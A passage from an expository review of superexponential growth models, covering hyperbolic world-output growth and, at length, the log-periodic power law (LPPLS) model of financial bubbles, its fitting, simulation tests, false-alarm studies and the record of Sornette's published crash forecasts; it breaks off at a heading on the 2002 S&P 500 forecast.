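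Whether growth follows one curve or several eras matters less to the long-run outlook than it might seem. Garfinkel notes that if growth has already jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50%, though lower than a hyperbola would suggest. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that all the jumps are in the past. The two readings differ mainly in timing, because under the eras reading decades of steady growth are normal between jumps and give little warning of the next one.

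### What could separate the two readings

World totals offer a single history with at most two jumps, and adding up regions blurs those jumps. Britain industrialised long before Japan, so the world's growth rate would have risen gradually even if each country's had jumped. It is just as easy to mistake smooth growth for separate eras. Christiano simulated histories of smooth but noisy growth and found that pairs of exponentials often fitted them well.

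Separate population histories for regions that had little contact would be much more useful. If growth depends on population size, it should have sped up within each region's farming era, and been faster in regions with larger populations. Under the rival account, each region should have had one burst of growth when farming arrived, then roughly steady growth. Roodman considered such a test but found too little data. The atlas gives figures for only seven dates in the Americas before European contact, and Eurasia is so large that its history is nearly the same as the world's.

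Archaeologists can estimate regional populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains at each date. Garfinkel saw bursts of growth in several such series around the start of intensive farming. Roodman called this his favourite part of the critique. Christiano doubts that the method can track population growth while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. It is also unclear whether archaeologists date the start of intensive farming independently or infer it from the burst.

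Evidence from before farming could also help decide between the two models. Christiano accepts that if population was flat then, rather than growing slowly, this would undermine continuous acceleration. Hanson cites discoveries that stone-tipped spears and settled villages date back further than archaeologists had thought as support for a gradual transition from foraging to farming. But a single accelerating curve also predicts gradual change, so these discoveries count against a sudden revolution without favouring Hanson's eras over the hyperbola.

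## The log-periodic model of price bubbles

There is only one history of world output, but financial markets have had many booms, each ending within a few years. The best-known accelerating curve for prices is the log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS) model, which Didier Sornette and his colleagues developed from the late 1990s. In this model, the logarithm of the price rises ever more steeply toward a critical time and oscillates around that trend faster as the critical time approaches. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a review of whether AI is in a financial bubble, still presents this formula as standard.

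Economists usually define a bubble as a price well above an asset's fundamental value, which nobody can measure precisely. Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, point out that if a price grows exponentially, the fundamental value may be growing exponentially too. They instead define a bubble as a temporary period of faster-than-exponential price growth, which an analyst can look for using prices alone. The drawback is that the stock of a company whose prospects were improving at an accelerating rate would also count as a bubble.

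### Why crash risk makes prices accelerate

The economic argument comes from *Crashes as Critical Points* (2000), by Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette. In their model, investors know that a crash may come but not when, and they will hold the asset only if its gains make up for the possible loss. For simplicity, the asset pays no dividends, and investors are content to break even on average.

Suppose a crash would cut the price by a fraction κ. The hazard rate, h, is the probability per unit of time that the crash happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Over a short time dt, investors gain μ·dt from the rising price and lose κ with probability h·dt. They break even on average if

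μ·dt − κ·h·dt = 0, which means μ = κ·h

If a crash would halve the price and has a 1% chance of happening this month, the price must rise by about 0.5% to keep investors in. If the chance is 10%, it must rise by about 5%. As long as there is no crash, the price therefore grows at a rate proportional to the hazard rate, so it grows faster when a crash becomes more likely.

In the model's derivation, the price rises because the crash risk rises, and the price has no effect on the risk. This differs from the everyday account of a bubble, in which rising prices attract buyers who push prices higher still. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016) use the everyday account to introduce the model in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*. Johansen and colleagues also tried a version in which a higher price makes the hazard rate climb faster. In that version, the price approaches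 an ordinary hyperbola and becomes infinite at the critical time. The standard LPPLS formula comes from the version without this feedback.

### Where the crash risk comes from

To explain why the hazard rate would rise, Johansen and colleagues assume that traders imitate one another. Each trader in a network takes one of two positions, such as buying or selling, depending partly on what their neighbours do and partly on chance. When imitation is weak, the chance influences mostly cancel out, leaving about as many buyers as sellers. Stronger imitation produces larger groups of traders who agree. At a critical strength, even a tiny influence can tip the whole network to one side, and if everyone sells at once, the market crashes.

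Physicists use the same equations for atoms lining up in a magnet. As imitation approaches its critical strength, the network's sensitivity to small influences rises as a power of the remaining distance. Johansen and colleagues assume that imitation strengthens smoothly over time and that the hazard rate behaves in a similar way:

h(t) ∝ (t_c − t)^(m−1), with m between 0 and 1

They also get this result more simply by letting the hazard rate grow in proportion to a power of its own level. This is the hyperbolic equation with the hazard rate in place of population and a scale exponent above 1. The crash risk therefore grows hyperbolically in this model, and the price accelerates as a consequence.

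The network model justifies the shape of the hazard-rate curve better than its exponent. If traders are arranged on a square grid, the sensitivity rises as the distance from the critical point to the power −7/4, and a hazard rate with that exponent would make the price infinite at t_c. Johansen and colleagues rule this out by requiring an exponent between −1 and 0, and they do not claim that the hazard rate and the sensitivity match exactly. Seyrich and Sornette later derived a diverging hazard rate from clusters of traders who share an opinion, in *Micro-foundation using percolation theory of the finite-time singular behavior* (2016). In their model, a crash can start when a large enough cluster switches from buying to selling. They say the power law had only been postulated until then.

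### The formula

Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the price. Without oscillations, the expected log price is A + B'(t_c − t)^m. The table shows an example with m = 1/3, in which a crash would halve the price. The price starts at 50 and would reach 100 at t_c, 1,000 days later.

| Days before t_c | Price | Growth rate per day | Hazard rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.02% | 0.05% |
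| 125 | 71 | 0.09% | 0.18% |
| 27 | 81 | 0.26% | 0.51% |
| 8 | 87 | 0.58% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 93 | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 0 | 100 | infinite | infinite |

The growth rate rises a hundredfold between the first row and the last day, but the price less than doubles. The price stays finite at t_c because the high growth rates last too briefly to add much. On a hyperbola, the growth rate doubles whenever the time left before t_c halves. With m between 0 and 1, the LPPLS growth rate rises more slowly than that, so the growth is superexponential but not hyperbolic.

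The full formula adds a term for the oscillations:

expected log price = A + B'(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m·cos(ω·ln(t_c − t) − φ)

Most papers write B' as plain B, but it is a different quantity from the scale exponent B. The table gives each parameter's role, with the usual ranges of m and ω from Filimonov and Sornette.

| Parameter | What it sets | Usual value in a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| t_c | When the bubble ends | After the last observation |
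| A | Log price at t_c | – |
| B' | How far the trend is below A one day before t_c | Negative |
| m | How late the acceleration comes | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| C | Size of the oscillations | Small compared with B' |
| ω | How closely the oscillations follow one another | 6 to 13 |
| φ | Where the peaks fall | Any |

If m were 1, growth would be exponential. The lower m is, the more the acceleration is concentrated just before t_c. Researchers use a positive B', which turns the curve upside down, to describe "negative bubbles", in which a price falls faster and faster until it rebounds.

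The usual range for ω, which starts at 6, would exclude many past bubbles. Filimonov and colleagues cite a compilation of historical bubbles in which m averages 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.18, and ω averages 6.35, with a standard deviation of 1.55. Both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, so about 40% of those bubbles would have an ω below 6. Researchers set the limit that high because a slow oscillation may be only a bend in the trend that the power law doesn't capture. The precaution is sensible, but it also leaves open how many of the oscillations in the historical record were real.

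### Oscillations that quicken

The oscillations come from a different arrangement of the traders. Markets include everyone from individuals to pension funds, so Johansen and colleagues replaced the grid with a hierarchy. They started with two linked traders and replaced the link with a diamond, in which two new traders are each linked to both of the original ones. They replaced each of the diamond's four links in the same way, and kept repeating the process with the new links. After five rounds, the network has 684 traders. Most have two neighbours, but the original pair have 32 each. In such a network, the hazard rate still rises as a power law, but it also oscillates.

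*Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (Yan, Woodard and Sornette, 2010) offers another explanation. Trend followers push the price up, while value investors push it back toward what they think the asset is worth. Because both groups take time to act, the price repeatedly overshoots. The two explanations lead to the same formula, so a good fit can't show which is right.

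The oscillations are called log-periodic because they repeat at equal steps in the logarithm of the time left. A cosine repeats every 2π, so from one peak to the next, the time left shrinks by the ratio

λ = e^(2π/ω)

If ω is 9.06, λ is 2. Relative to its trend, the price then peaks 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 days before t_c, so each gap between peaks is twice as long as the next. If ω is 6.35, each gap is about 2.7 times as long as the next.

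An analyst can use this pattern to estimate t_c, but with only a few peaks, small errors in their timing cause much larger errors in the estimate. If peaks occur on days 0, 200 and 300, the gaps are halving, and the remaining ones will be 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. These add up to 100 days, which puts t_c at day 400. If random price movements delay the third peak by ten days, the gaps are 200 and 110, their ratio is 1.82, and t_c moves to day 444. If the third peak comes ten days early, t_c moves to day 364.

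The model's own economics also requires the oscillations to be small. A hazard rate can't be negative, so the expected price can never fall before the crash. This is approximately the condition that the damping parameter,

D = m|B'|/(ω|C|)

is at least 1. With m = 1/3 and ω = 6.35, C can be no more than about 5% of B'. In the example in the first table, the largest oscillation allowed 125 days before t_c would then move the price by less than 2%. A share price that moves by 1% on a typical day wanders by about 11% over 125 days, so ordinary noise could easily hide the oscillations.

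Many of the early published fits broke this condition. Brée and Joseph noticed that the fitted curves sometimes fell, and concluded that the break-even argument could not explain those bubbles. In *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011) call this point "well taken and convincing". They reply that some bubbles may obey the break-even condition while others don't. Researchers could then still use the formula for bubbles that don't obey it, but without the economic argument that led to the formula.

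### Fitting the curve

An analyst chooses a window of daily prices, from a start date t₁ to an end date t₂, takes their logarithms, and estimates the model's seven parameters by least squares. Sornette and colleagues recommend using the log price when the size of a crash is proportional to the price, as the derivation assumes.

Fitting the formula used to be difficult. A, B' and C enter it linearly, so ordinary regression can find them once t_c, m, ω and φ are known. But a search over those four parameters runs into many local minima, where every small change makes the fit worse although a better fit exists elsewhere. Researchers relied on general-purpose search methods that could not guarantee finding the best fit.

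Filimonov and Sornette made the search much easier by expanding the cosine:

C·cos(ω·ln(t_c − t) − φ) = C₁·cos(ω·ln(t_c − t)) + C₂·sin(ω·ln(t_c − t))

where C₁ = C·cos φ and C₂ = C·sin φ. The phase φ disappears into two linear parameters, which leaves t_c, m and ω as the only nonlinear ones. For any trial values of these three, a regression immediately gives the best A, B', C₁ and C₂, along with the size of the remaining error. A computer then adjusts the three trial values until the error stops falling, and repeats the search from several starting points.

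Filimonov and Sornette tested this by fitting the curve to six-month windows of the Shanghai Composite index from 1999 to 2011, trying critical times up to 90 days after each window. They never found more than three minima, and 20 searches from random starting points were enough to find them all. Most windows that qualified as bubbles had only one minimum.

They also suggest treating t_c separately. The analyst fixes t_c at one date, finds the best m and ω for it, records the error and moves on to the next date. A plot of the error against t_c then shows whether one date fits clearly better than the others or a wide range of dates fits almost equally well. Filimonov and colleagues developed this idea into intervals for t_c that allow for uncertainty about the other parameters. They treat separate groups of plausible dates as different scenarios. These intervals are more informative than a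 single date, but they still depend on the assumption that the price follows the LPPLS formula.

### Filtering the fits

The search always produces a best fit, even when there is no bubble. LPPLS is flexible because it has seven parameters, and Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan (2026) stress in *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* that its oscillating term can fit almost any smoothly accelerating curve. Researchers therefore also require plausible parameters and enough oscillations.

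The exact requirements vary. The table compares those in *Dissection of Bitcoin's Multiscale Bubble History from January 2012 to February 2018* (Gerlach, Demos and Sornette, 2018) with those in *Detection of Chinese Stock Market Bubbles with LPPLS Confidence Indicator* (Shu and Zhu, 2019).

| Requirement | Gerlach and colleagues | Shu and Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| m | Between 0 and 1 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
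| ω | 4 to 25 | 2 to 25 |
| Time from end of window to t_c | At most the length of the window | At most a fifth of the length of the window |
| Damping D | At least 0.5 | At least 1 |
| Full oscillations in the window | At least 2.5, if C is at least 5% of B' | At least 1.25 |
| Largest error in the fitted price | No limit | 15% |

Shu and Zhu add two statistical tests, one to check that the oscillations repeat in the logarithm of the time left and one to check that the price tends to return to the fitted curve after straying from it. The lower damping limit of 0.5 allows fitted prices to fall at times. Filimonov and colleagues justify relaxing the limit on the grounds that the strict version assumes a crash is a single jump, whereas real crashes last weeks or months.

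The number of oscillations depends on the ratio of the time left at the start of the window to the time left at the end:

number of oscillations = (ω/2π)·ln[(t_c − t₁)/(t_c − t₂)]

A window from 500 to 50 days before t_c contains 2.3 oscillations when ω is 6.35, which is enough for Shu and Zhu but too few for Gerlach and colleagues. However, Gerlach and colleagues apply their minimum only when the oscillations are large enough, so a curve with almost no oscillation can pass their filters. A bubble signal may therefore reflect only a smoothly accelerating price.

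### Many windows and the confidence indicator

The choice of start date matters too. Sornette and colleagues call the start of a bubble elusive because the price is at first barely above its fundamental value. They therefore advise against relying on a single window.

Sornette, Demos and colleagues, in *Real-time prediction and post-mortem analysis of the Shanghai 2015 stock market bubble*, introduced a measure, the LPPLS confidence indicator, that combines many windows. It is the share of windows ending on a given day whose fits pass all the filters. Shu and Zhu compute it in five steps:

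1. Fix the end date t₂ and create windows of 750, 745, 740 and so on down to 50 trading days, which makes 141 windows.
2. Set the ranges of m, ω and t_c to search.
3. Fit the curve to each window.
4. Apply the filters and count the fits that pass.
5. Divide that count by 141.

They then move the end date forward by five trading days and start again. Each reading uses only prices up to its end date, so an analyst could have calculated it at the time. For the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, the highest reading in 2007 was 0.27, meaning that 38 of the 141 windows passed.

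Gerlach and colleagues compute three indicators for Bitcoin, using windows of 30 to 120 days, 100 to 240 days and 200 to 720 days. A short bubble may appear only in the first and a long one mainly in the last. Some readings reach 1, meaning every window passed.

Despite its name, the indicator is not the probability of a bubble or a crash. Its level depends on the filters and the lengths of the windows, so a reading of 0.27 under one set of rules may be stronger evidence than 0.5 under another. The windows also overlap heavily. The 750-day and 745-day windows differ by only five days of data, so 38 passing windows amount to far fewer than 38 independent confirmations. A high reading shows that the pattern doesn't depend on one lucky start date. But all the windows end on the same day, so an unusual run of recent prices can affect them all.

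### What the critical time means

In LPPLS, t_c is the time when the bubble ends if it has not already crashed. It is also the most likely time for a crash, but a crash can come earlier or not at all. The bubble must have some chance of reaching t_c without a crash, because investors who were certain of a crash by then would sell beforehand, and the bubble could not form.

Under the break-even condition, the probability of reaching t_c without a crash is (p₀/p_c)^(1/κ), where p₀ is the starting price and p_c is the price at t_c. In the earlier example, the price doubles and a crash would halve it, so the probability is (1/2)², or one in four. The crash has a one in two chance of coming more than 125 days before t_c and a one in four chance of coming in the last 125 days. It is more likely on the final day than on any other, but that probability is still less than 4%, so even someone who knew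 t_c exactly could not predict the crash date with much confidence. Johansen and colleagues describe a crash before t_c as not very likely, but in this example the crash is much more likely to come months early than close to t_c.

Knowing t_c would not bring easy profits either, because the investors in the model already know it and the price rises just fast enough to compensate them for the risk of a crash.

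A bubble can also end without a crash, and Yan and colleagues cite preliminary research suggesting that about a third do. After t_c, the price may level off or return to exponential growth, and the model doesn't predict which. It also doesn't cover crashes caused by outside news. Sornette and colleagues write that about two-thirds of crashes originate within the market, but the counts they cite are lower. Of 49 exceptionally large price falls, 25 followed a bubble. Among those in world market indices alone, 19 of 31 did.

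These allowances make a forecast of t_c hard to score. A crash two months early, a plateau on the predicted date and a return to slower growth are all compatible with the model. In a fair test, the forecaster states in advance what will count as the end of the bubble and how close to t_c it must come.

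## Tests on simulated data

Researchers can test a fitting method by generating artificial series from a chosen equation, adding noise, and checking whether the method recovers the parameters they used. They can learn more this way than from real data, where nobody can check an estimated critical time, t_c, until the date arrives, and even then there is only one outcome. A method that estimates t_c poorly on data from its own model is unlikely to do better on real prices. Researchers can also run the method on series with no singularity to measure how often it falsely detects one.

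### When the curves separate

The further apart the rival curves are, the earlier any method can succeed. If an exponential and a hyperbola with B = 1 start at the same level and with the same growth rate, then after a fraction u of the time to t_c, the exponential has grown by a factor of e^u and the hyperbola by a factor of 1/(1 − u).

| Time to t_c elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbola | Gap | Largest gap after refitting | Typical gap after refitting |
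|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.33 | 4% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 1.65 | 2.00 | 21% | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| 75% | 2.12 | 4.00 | 89% | 22% | 6.6% |

The last two columns matter in practice because an analyst doesn't know the true starting growth rate, and so has to compare the hyperbola with the exponential that best fits the data. When the data end halfway to t_c, that exponential's growth rate is 36% higher than the hyperbola's starting rate. It runs slightly below the data at both ends and slightly above them in the middle. The gap is always less than 5%, whereas it reaches 21% for an exponential with the hyperbola's starting growth rate.

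If each observation has an independent error of about 5%, an analyst halfway to t_c needs about 33 evenly spaced observations for the bend in the data to be twice its standard error. A quarter of the way to t_c, the same test takes about 1,000 observations. With errors of 20%, it takes about 500 even at the halfway point. Detecting the bend early therefore requires very accurate measurements or a great many of them, and extra measurements help much less if their errors are correlated.

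### How well a fit recovers the critical time

The LPPLS bubble model has seven parameters, which makes t_c even harder to estimate. Brée, Challet and Peirano, in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, attribute the difficulty to sloppiness, meaning that the quality of the fit depends strongly on some combinations of parameters and hardly at all on others. The fitting error is like a long valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor. The data determine the valley's location well, but a little noise can move its lowest point a long way along the floor.

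Brée and colleagues measured this for the Hang Seng, Hong Kong's main share index, over the 834 days before its 1987 crash. They calculated how sharply the error curves upward as the parameters move away from the best fit in each direction. For log prices, the curvature in the steepest direction was about two billion times that in the flattest, which was almost entirely a change in t_c. The nearly flat directions also mixed t_c with the frequency and phase of the oscillations, so an analyst can change t_c and keep almost the same fit by adjusting the other two. This would explain why adding or removing a single day of data sometimes changes whether a fit indicates a bubble.

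The size of that ratio depends partly on the units. A one-unit change in t_c is only a day, while a one-unit change in the exponent m is enormous. Measuring time in trading years would raise the curvature for t_c about 60,000-fold without making t_c easier to estimate.

The simulation by Brée and colleagues avoids this problem because it gives the error in days. They took a log-periodic curve with the parameters of the 1987 Hang Seng fit and added noise like that in the real data. Each day's noise was 94% of the previous day's plus a new random shock. They generated 1,000 such series and fitted the formula to longer and longer stretches of each.

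The average estimate of t_c across all 1,000 series settled on the true date about 60 trading days in advance. But a forecaster has only one series, and the standard deviation of single-series estimates was about half the time remaining, so the error in days shrank only as fast as the warning time. With 60 days to go, an estimate would typically miss by about 30 days, and a range of two standard deviations either way would run from the present day to 120 days ahead.

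This was also a favourable case, because Brée and colleagues chose the 1987 crash for how well the formula fits it, and parameters from other crashes gave worse results. Yet several published forecasts had given narrower ranges for t_c. Those forecasters estimated dates from many overlapping data windows and treated the spread of the dates as the uncertainty. Because the windows share most of their noise, that spread may not match the error that a new set of shocks would cause.

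Brée and colleagues also fitted the formula to real data without its oscillations. Their estimates of t_c were only slightly less precise, even though the quickening oscillations are supposed to help locate it.

Sornette and colleagues accept that sloppiness is real but argue that a suitable method can handle it. Brée and colleagues used a standard algorithm that moves downhill from a starting point and can get stuck in a local minimum. Sornette and colleagues recommend starting with a taboo search, which explores widely and avoids returning to points it has already tried. They then refine the most promising candidates and keep several good fits instead of one. They also object that 834 days may be too long a window for the basic formula. That may be true of the real Hang Seng, but it can't explain the errors in the simulation, where the formula was correct by construction.

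To test their own method, they simulated 240 days of prices with a true t_c at day 300. They used 200 series with normally distributed noise and 200 with more frequent extreme values, and kept the ten best fits to each. The average estimate was about day 296 with normal noise and day 295 with more extreme values, and the standard deviation was between 20 and 21 days in both cases. They conclude that the method has significant skill in forecasting t_c. The standard deviation was about a third of the 60 days remaining, compared with half in the test by Brée and colleagues.

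Their test was easier in important respects. The noise was large, typically moving the price up by half or down by a third, but it was independent from day to day, so it averaged out quickly. Errors in real prices persist for weeks. The parameters also made the underlying trend rise about 39-fold in 240 days, far more than share indices rise in ordinary bubbles. The damping parameter D was 0.35, but the model's economics requires at least 1, so the simulated oscillations were almost three times as large as the theory allows. This made their timing much easier to see.

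A better search helps an analyst find the t_c that best fits the data, but noise has already moved that value away from the true t_c.

Sornette and colleagues account for the remaining uncertainty by forecasting a distribution of dates. One of their methods divides the gaps between the price and the fitted curve into blocks of, for example, 25 days, shuffles the blocks, adds them back to the curve and refits the model. Repeating this many times shows how far t_c might have moved if the shocks had come in a different order. This measures uncertainty better than moving the window does, because it creates new noise while preserving most of the dependence between neighbouring days. But every artificial series is built around the fitted curve, so the resulting range of dates doesn't account for the possibility that the price never followed such a curve.

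### False alarms in random data

Grobys (2025), in *Log-periodicity*, ran the LPPLS method on series with no log-periodic structure to test a common check on the residuals, the gaps between the log price and the fitted curve. If the price follows the curve, the residuals should keep returning to zero. If it doesn't, they might wander like a random walk. Researchers often apply a standard test for a random walk, the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, and count the fit as a genuine bubble signal if the test statistic falls below a threshold from published tables. A more negative statistic is stronger evidence against a random walk.

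Grobys randomly drew monthly returns, allowing repeats, from the 1871 to 2022 record of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. He compounded them into an artificial price history of the same length. This keeps the average growth and the occasional extreme months but destroys the order of the returns, so any acceleration or regular oscillation arises by chance. He made 1,000 such histories, then did the same with daily returns from 1980 to 1986 and with daily gold futures from 2015 to 2024. He fitted the LPPLS formula to each history and tested the residuals.

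| | S&P 500, monthly | S&P 500, daily | Gold, daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms at the 1% level | 84.8% | 82.8% | 81.0% |
| False alarms at the 5% level | 96.9% | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| Standard 1% threshold | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Corrected 1% threshold | −5.24 | −5.19 | −5.05 |
| Result for the real series | −3.23 | −2.62 | −4.62 |
| Artificial histories with a stronger result | 60% | 81% | 6% |

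A test at the 1% level should give a false positive in 1% of random histories, but this one did so in more than 80%. The published thresholds are meant for raw data, not residuals from a fitted curve. A flexible curve fitted as closely as possible leaves residuals that keep crossing zero, whatever produced the data. Grobys corrected for this by setting new thresholds from the results for the random histories.

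Both S&P 500 samples came from earlier LPPLS studies. They passed the standard test at the 1% level but failed the corrected one even at the 10% level, and both gave weaker evidence of a bubble than most of the random histories did. Gold passed at the 10% level but not at 5%. Grobys repeated the monthly experiment with blocks of consecutive returns, which preserved some of the dependence between neighbouring months, and reached the same conclusion.

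The daily S&P 500 sample ends 202 trading days before the crash of 19 October 1987, so the test missed one of the best-known bubbles in the literature. Grobys thinks this shows that the test has limited power, meaning it often misses real effects. An acceleration in the last few months can easily be lost in seven years of data. The result therefore removes one piece of evidence for a bubble but doesn't show that there wasn't one. His artificial histories were all random, so they measure how often the test gives false alarms, not how often it misses bubbles.

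The study also confirms that the data determine t_c only weakly. On the same daily sample, two earlier studies had put the critical time 158 and 294 trading days ahead, and Grobys got 109. For the monthly series, he started the search from 500 random points, and 263 of them led to an acceptable solution. The critical times of these solutions ranged from about two and a half years to 152 years after the end of the data, and 152 years was the latest he allowed. Yet the best solution's squared error was only about 0.1% below the median.

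Lin, Ren and Sornette (2009) found a much lower false-alarm rate in *A Consistent Model of 'Explosive' Financial Bubbles With Mean-Reversing Residuals*. They simulated 2,000 price histories with a GARCH model, in which turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days, and fewer than 0.2% looked like bubbles. Grobys argues that their simulated prices may not have been realistic enough.

The difference in how the two studies used parameter limits probably matters more. Lin and colleagues fitted each series and then rejected those whose parameters fell outside the usual ranges, which removed nearly all of them. Grobys searched only within such ranges, so every fit met them. His range for the frequency ω was also wider. More than half of his fits to artificial monthly data had an ω below 6, which Lin and colleagues would have rejected. The false-alarm rate of over 80% is therefore a reason for caution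 about studies that force the parameters into range and then rely on the residual test, but it is not an estimate for every set of LPPLS filters.

This doesn't settle the whole disagreement, because Lin and colleagues also found that the residuals from most of their simulated series were consistent with a random walk, whereas Grobys found the opposite in most of his.

### Two assumptions about errors

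Whether the 1987 bubble counts as evidence for the LPPLS model also depends on how the residuals behave. According to Lin and colleagues, Chang and Feigenbaum (2006) found that a model with no log-periodic structure explained returns better than the LPPLS model did. Lin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after changing the assumption about errors.

The models in each pair were compared using a Bayes factor. This is the ratio of the probabilities of the observed returns under the two models, each averaged over the parameter values considered plausible beforehand. The averaging penalises unnecessary parameters, because a flexible model's average includes many values that explain the data badly.

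Chang and Feigenbaum assumed that errors follow a random walk, so each day's return is the return implied by the curve plus an independent shock with a permanent effect on the price. The curve then affects only average returns, and that effect is about a tenth the size of daily noise. Using hourly prices instead of daily ones would hardly help, because it wouldn't reduce the noise in the total return over a year.

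Lin and colleagues added a force that pulls the price back toward the curve. They estimated that this force closes about 3% of the gap each trading day, so half of any shock disappears in about 23 days. For the S&P 500 from January 1984 to September 1987, their model had a Bayes factor of about 150 over a random walk with constant average growth. The same program reproduced the earlier negative result when they used Chang and Feigenbaum's assumption, so the difference came from the treatment of errors and not from a mistake in the calculation.

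A simple example shows why that assumption matters. If prices receive a random shock of about 1% a day, a random walk will typically be about 31% away from its expected path after the roughly 950 trading days in that sample. If a pull toward the path also closes 3% of the gap each day, the typical distance never rises much above 4%. A price that stays within a few percent of a curve for almost four years is strong evidence for the curve if the analyst chose it in advance. But analysts fit the curve to the same prices, and Grobys's random histories show that unrelated prices can easily seem to return to a curve that was fitted to them.

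Assuming a random walk also introduces a bias, because it means treating every departure from the curve as permanent and ignoring the information in price levels. If investors did keep bringing the price back to an accelerating path, a test on returns alone would be unlikely to detect the pattern.

The factor of 150 is hard to interpret even on its own terms. The model of Lin and colleagues differs from its rival in two ways, an accelerating curve and a pull toward that curve, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. A fairer rival would have been a model in which the price returns to an ordinary exponential trend. If that model did almost as well, most of the advantage would come from the pull rather than the acceleration.

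Lin and colleagues also used some hindsight in choosing which parameter values were plausible. They centred t_c about 30 days after the end of the data, citing the known date of the crash, and based the expected strength of the pull on earlier fits to the same period. These choices favour their model, though it isn't clear by how much.

Lin and colleagues' comparison does not support the oscillations, the most distinctive part of the LPPLS formula. A version with the accelerating trend and the pull but no oscillations did slightly better than the full model. They suggest that the Bayesian method penalised the extra parameters too heavily for such a small sample, which is possible.

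### Estimating the scale exponent

For world output, the main quantity to recover is the scale exponent B. Roodman used simulated histories to compare Kremer's least-squares regression with the maximum likelihood method he uses himself, which picks the parameter values that make the data most probable.

He started each simulated history in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion and ran it with his preferred estimates, including a B of 0.552. He stopped it when output reached $100 trillion or after 25,000 years, and discarded histories that ended with less output than they began with. From each remaining history he took 36 observations with the same relative spacing as the real data, so a history lasting half as long had observations twice as close together. He then applied both methods to the same observations.

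| | Least squares | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fits that converged | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| Average error in B | +0.019 | −0.0008 |
| Standard deviation of estimated B | 0.136 | 0.05 |

Maximum likelihood failed slightly more often than least squares but was far more precise when it worked. Precision usually improves with the square root of the number of observations, so least squares would need about seven times as much data to be as precise.

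The difference has a large effect on forecasts. A noise-free hyperbola growing at 3.6% a year reaches infinity after 1/(0.036 × B) years. About 95% of the least-squares estimates of B would fall between roughly 0.30 and 0.84, which corresponds to a singularity 33 to 93 years away. With maximum likelihood, the range for B is about 0.45 to 0.65, or 43 to 62 years.

However, these figures apply only if Roodman's model is true, since every simulated history followed his equation. He writes that "Theory foreordains this result", because maximum likelihood is the most efficient method when the analyst has the right model. The simulation measures the size of that advantage with 36 observations, but it doesn't test whether world output follows the equation.

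The real record has long runs of unexpectedly fast and slow growth, which are a reason to doubt that a single equation with fixed parameters generated it. If growth came in a few long eras, there would be no single value of B to recover, though maximum likelihood could still return one with a small standard error. A harder test would be to simulate histories made of separate eras, fit the same equation to them, and see whether the estimates looked less precise.

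## How bubble forecasts turned out

According to Sornette's review *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014), log-periodic patterns appeared before "essentially all crashes on developed as well as emergent stock markets". Such patterns are much easier to find after a crash, when researchers know which market to study and where to end the data, so public forecasts made before the event are a harder test. The table lists seven such forecasts that Sornette and his colleagues made outside their formal experiment.

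| Market | Forecast made | What they forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese shares (Nikkei) | January 1999 | A 50% rise by the end of the year | A rise of about 37% |
| US shares (S&P 500) | August 2002 | A low in early to mid-2004, below 700 | A low in October 2002; above 1,100 by mid-2004 |
| UK house prices | 2003 | A peak in mid-2004 | Slower growth from 2004, a peak in 2007 |
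| US house prices | 2005 | A peak in mid-2006 | A peak in mid-2006 |
| Chinese shares | October 2007 | An end to the bubble in early 2008 | A peak in Shanghai on 16 October 2007 |
| Oil | June 2008 | A bubble under way | A peak on 3 July 2008 |
| Shanghai shares | 10 July 2009 | An end to the bubble, most likely on 17 to 27 July | A peak on 4 August 2009 |

The Nikkei forecast correctly predicted a rise when, by Sornette's account, other forecasters expected further falls. He puts the rise at more than 49%, but based on closing prices it was about 37% over the calendar year. The US housing forecast was right to within months. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues also count the UK forecast as a success in *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction* (2009), although UK house prices only slowed in 2004 and then kept rising for three years.

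### Oil and Chinese shares

Oil peaked at about $145 a barrel on 3 July 2008 and fell below $40 in December. Yan and colleagues present this as a successful prediction, with an 80% window for the critical time of 17 May to 14 July. The group did diagnose the bubble in June 2008, before the peak, but it calculated the window after the crash, so the window isn't an advance forecast. The fits used only prices up to 23 May, but the group already knew the date of the peak when it chose the settings, such as keeping only fits whose critical time fell within six months of the last price.

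The Shanghai forecast is better evidence because the group posted its dates online on 10 July 2009. They gave a 60% probability that the bubble would end between 17 and 27 July, and the critical times from all ten of their fits fell between 10 July and 10 August. The index dropped by more than 5% on 29 July, recovered to a peak on 4 August and lost 22% over the month. It did not pass that peak until 2015. The peak came eight days after the 60% window closed but within the range of the ten fits. Someone who was sure the bubble would burst within six months, and picked a one-month window at random, would have been right about one time in six.

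The group's later accounts make the dating look more precise than it was. Jiang and colleagues report that new fits five days later "tightened up" the 80% window to 19 July–3 August. They had not published this narrower window, and it ended a day before the peak. Yan and colleagues reproduce a figure that they say documents the advance prediction, but its fits use prices up to 31 July, three weeks after the forecast.

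Sornette announced the earlier Chinese forecast at a hedge-fund conference in Stockholm on 18 October 2007. Fund managers at the conference replied that the Chinese government would not allow a fall before the Beijing Olympics in August 2008. The Shanghai index had peaked two days before the talk. Jiang and colleagues judge the forecast by a different index, of Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong, which peaked on 2 November and lost 77% within a year. Sornette was right that there was a bubble, but it ended months before the predicted date.

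### The 2002 forecast for the S&P 500

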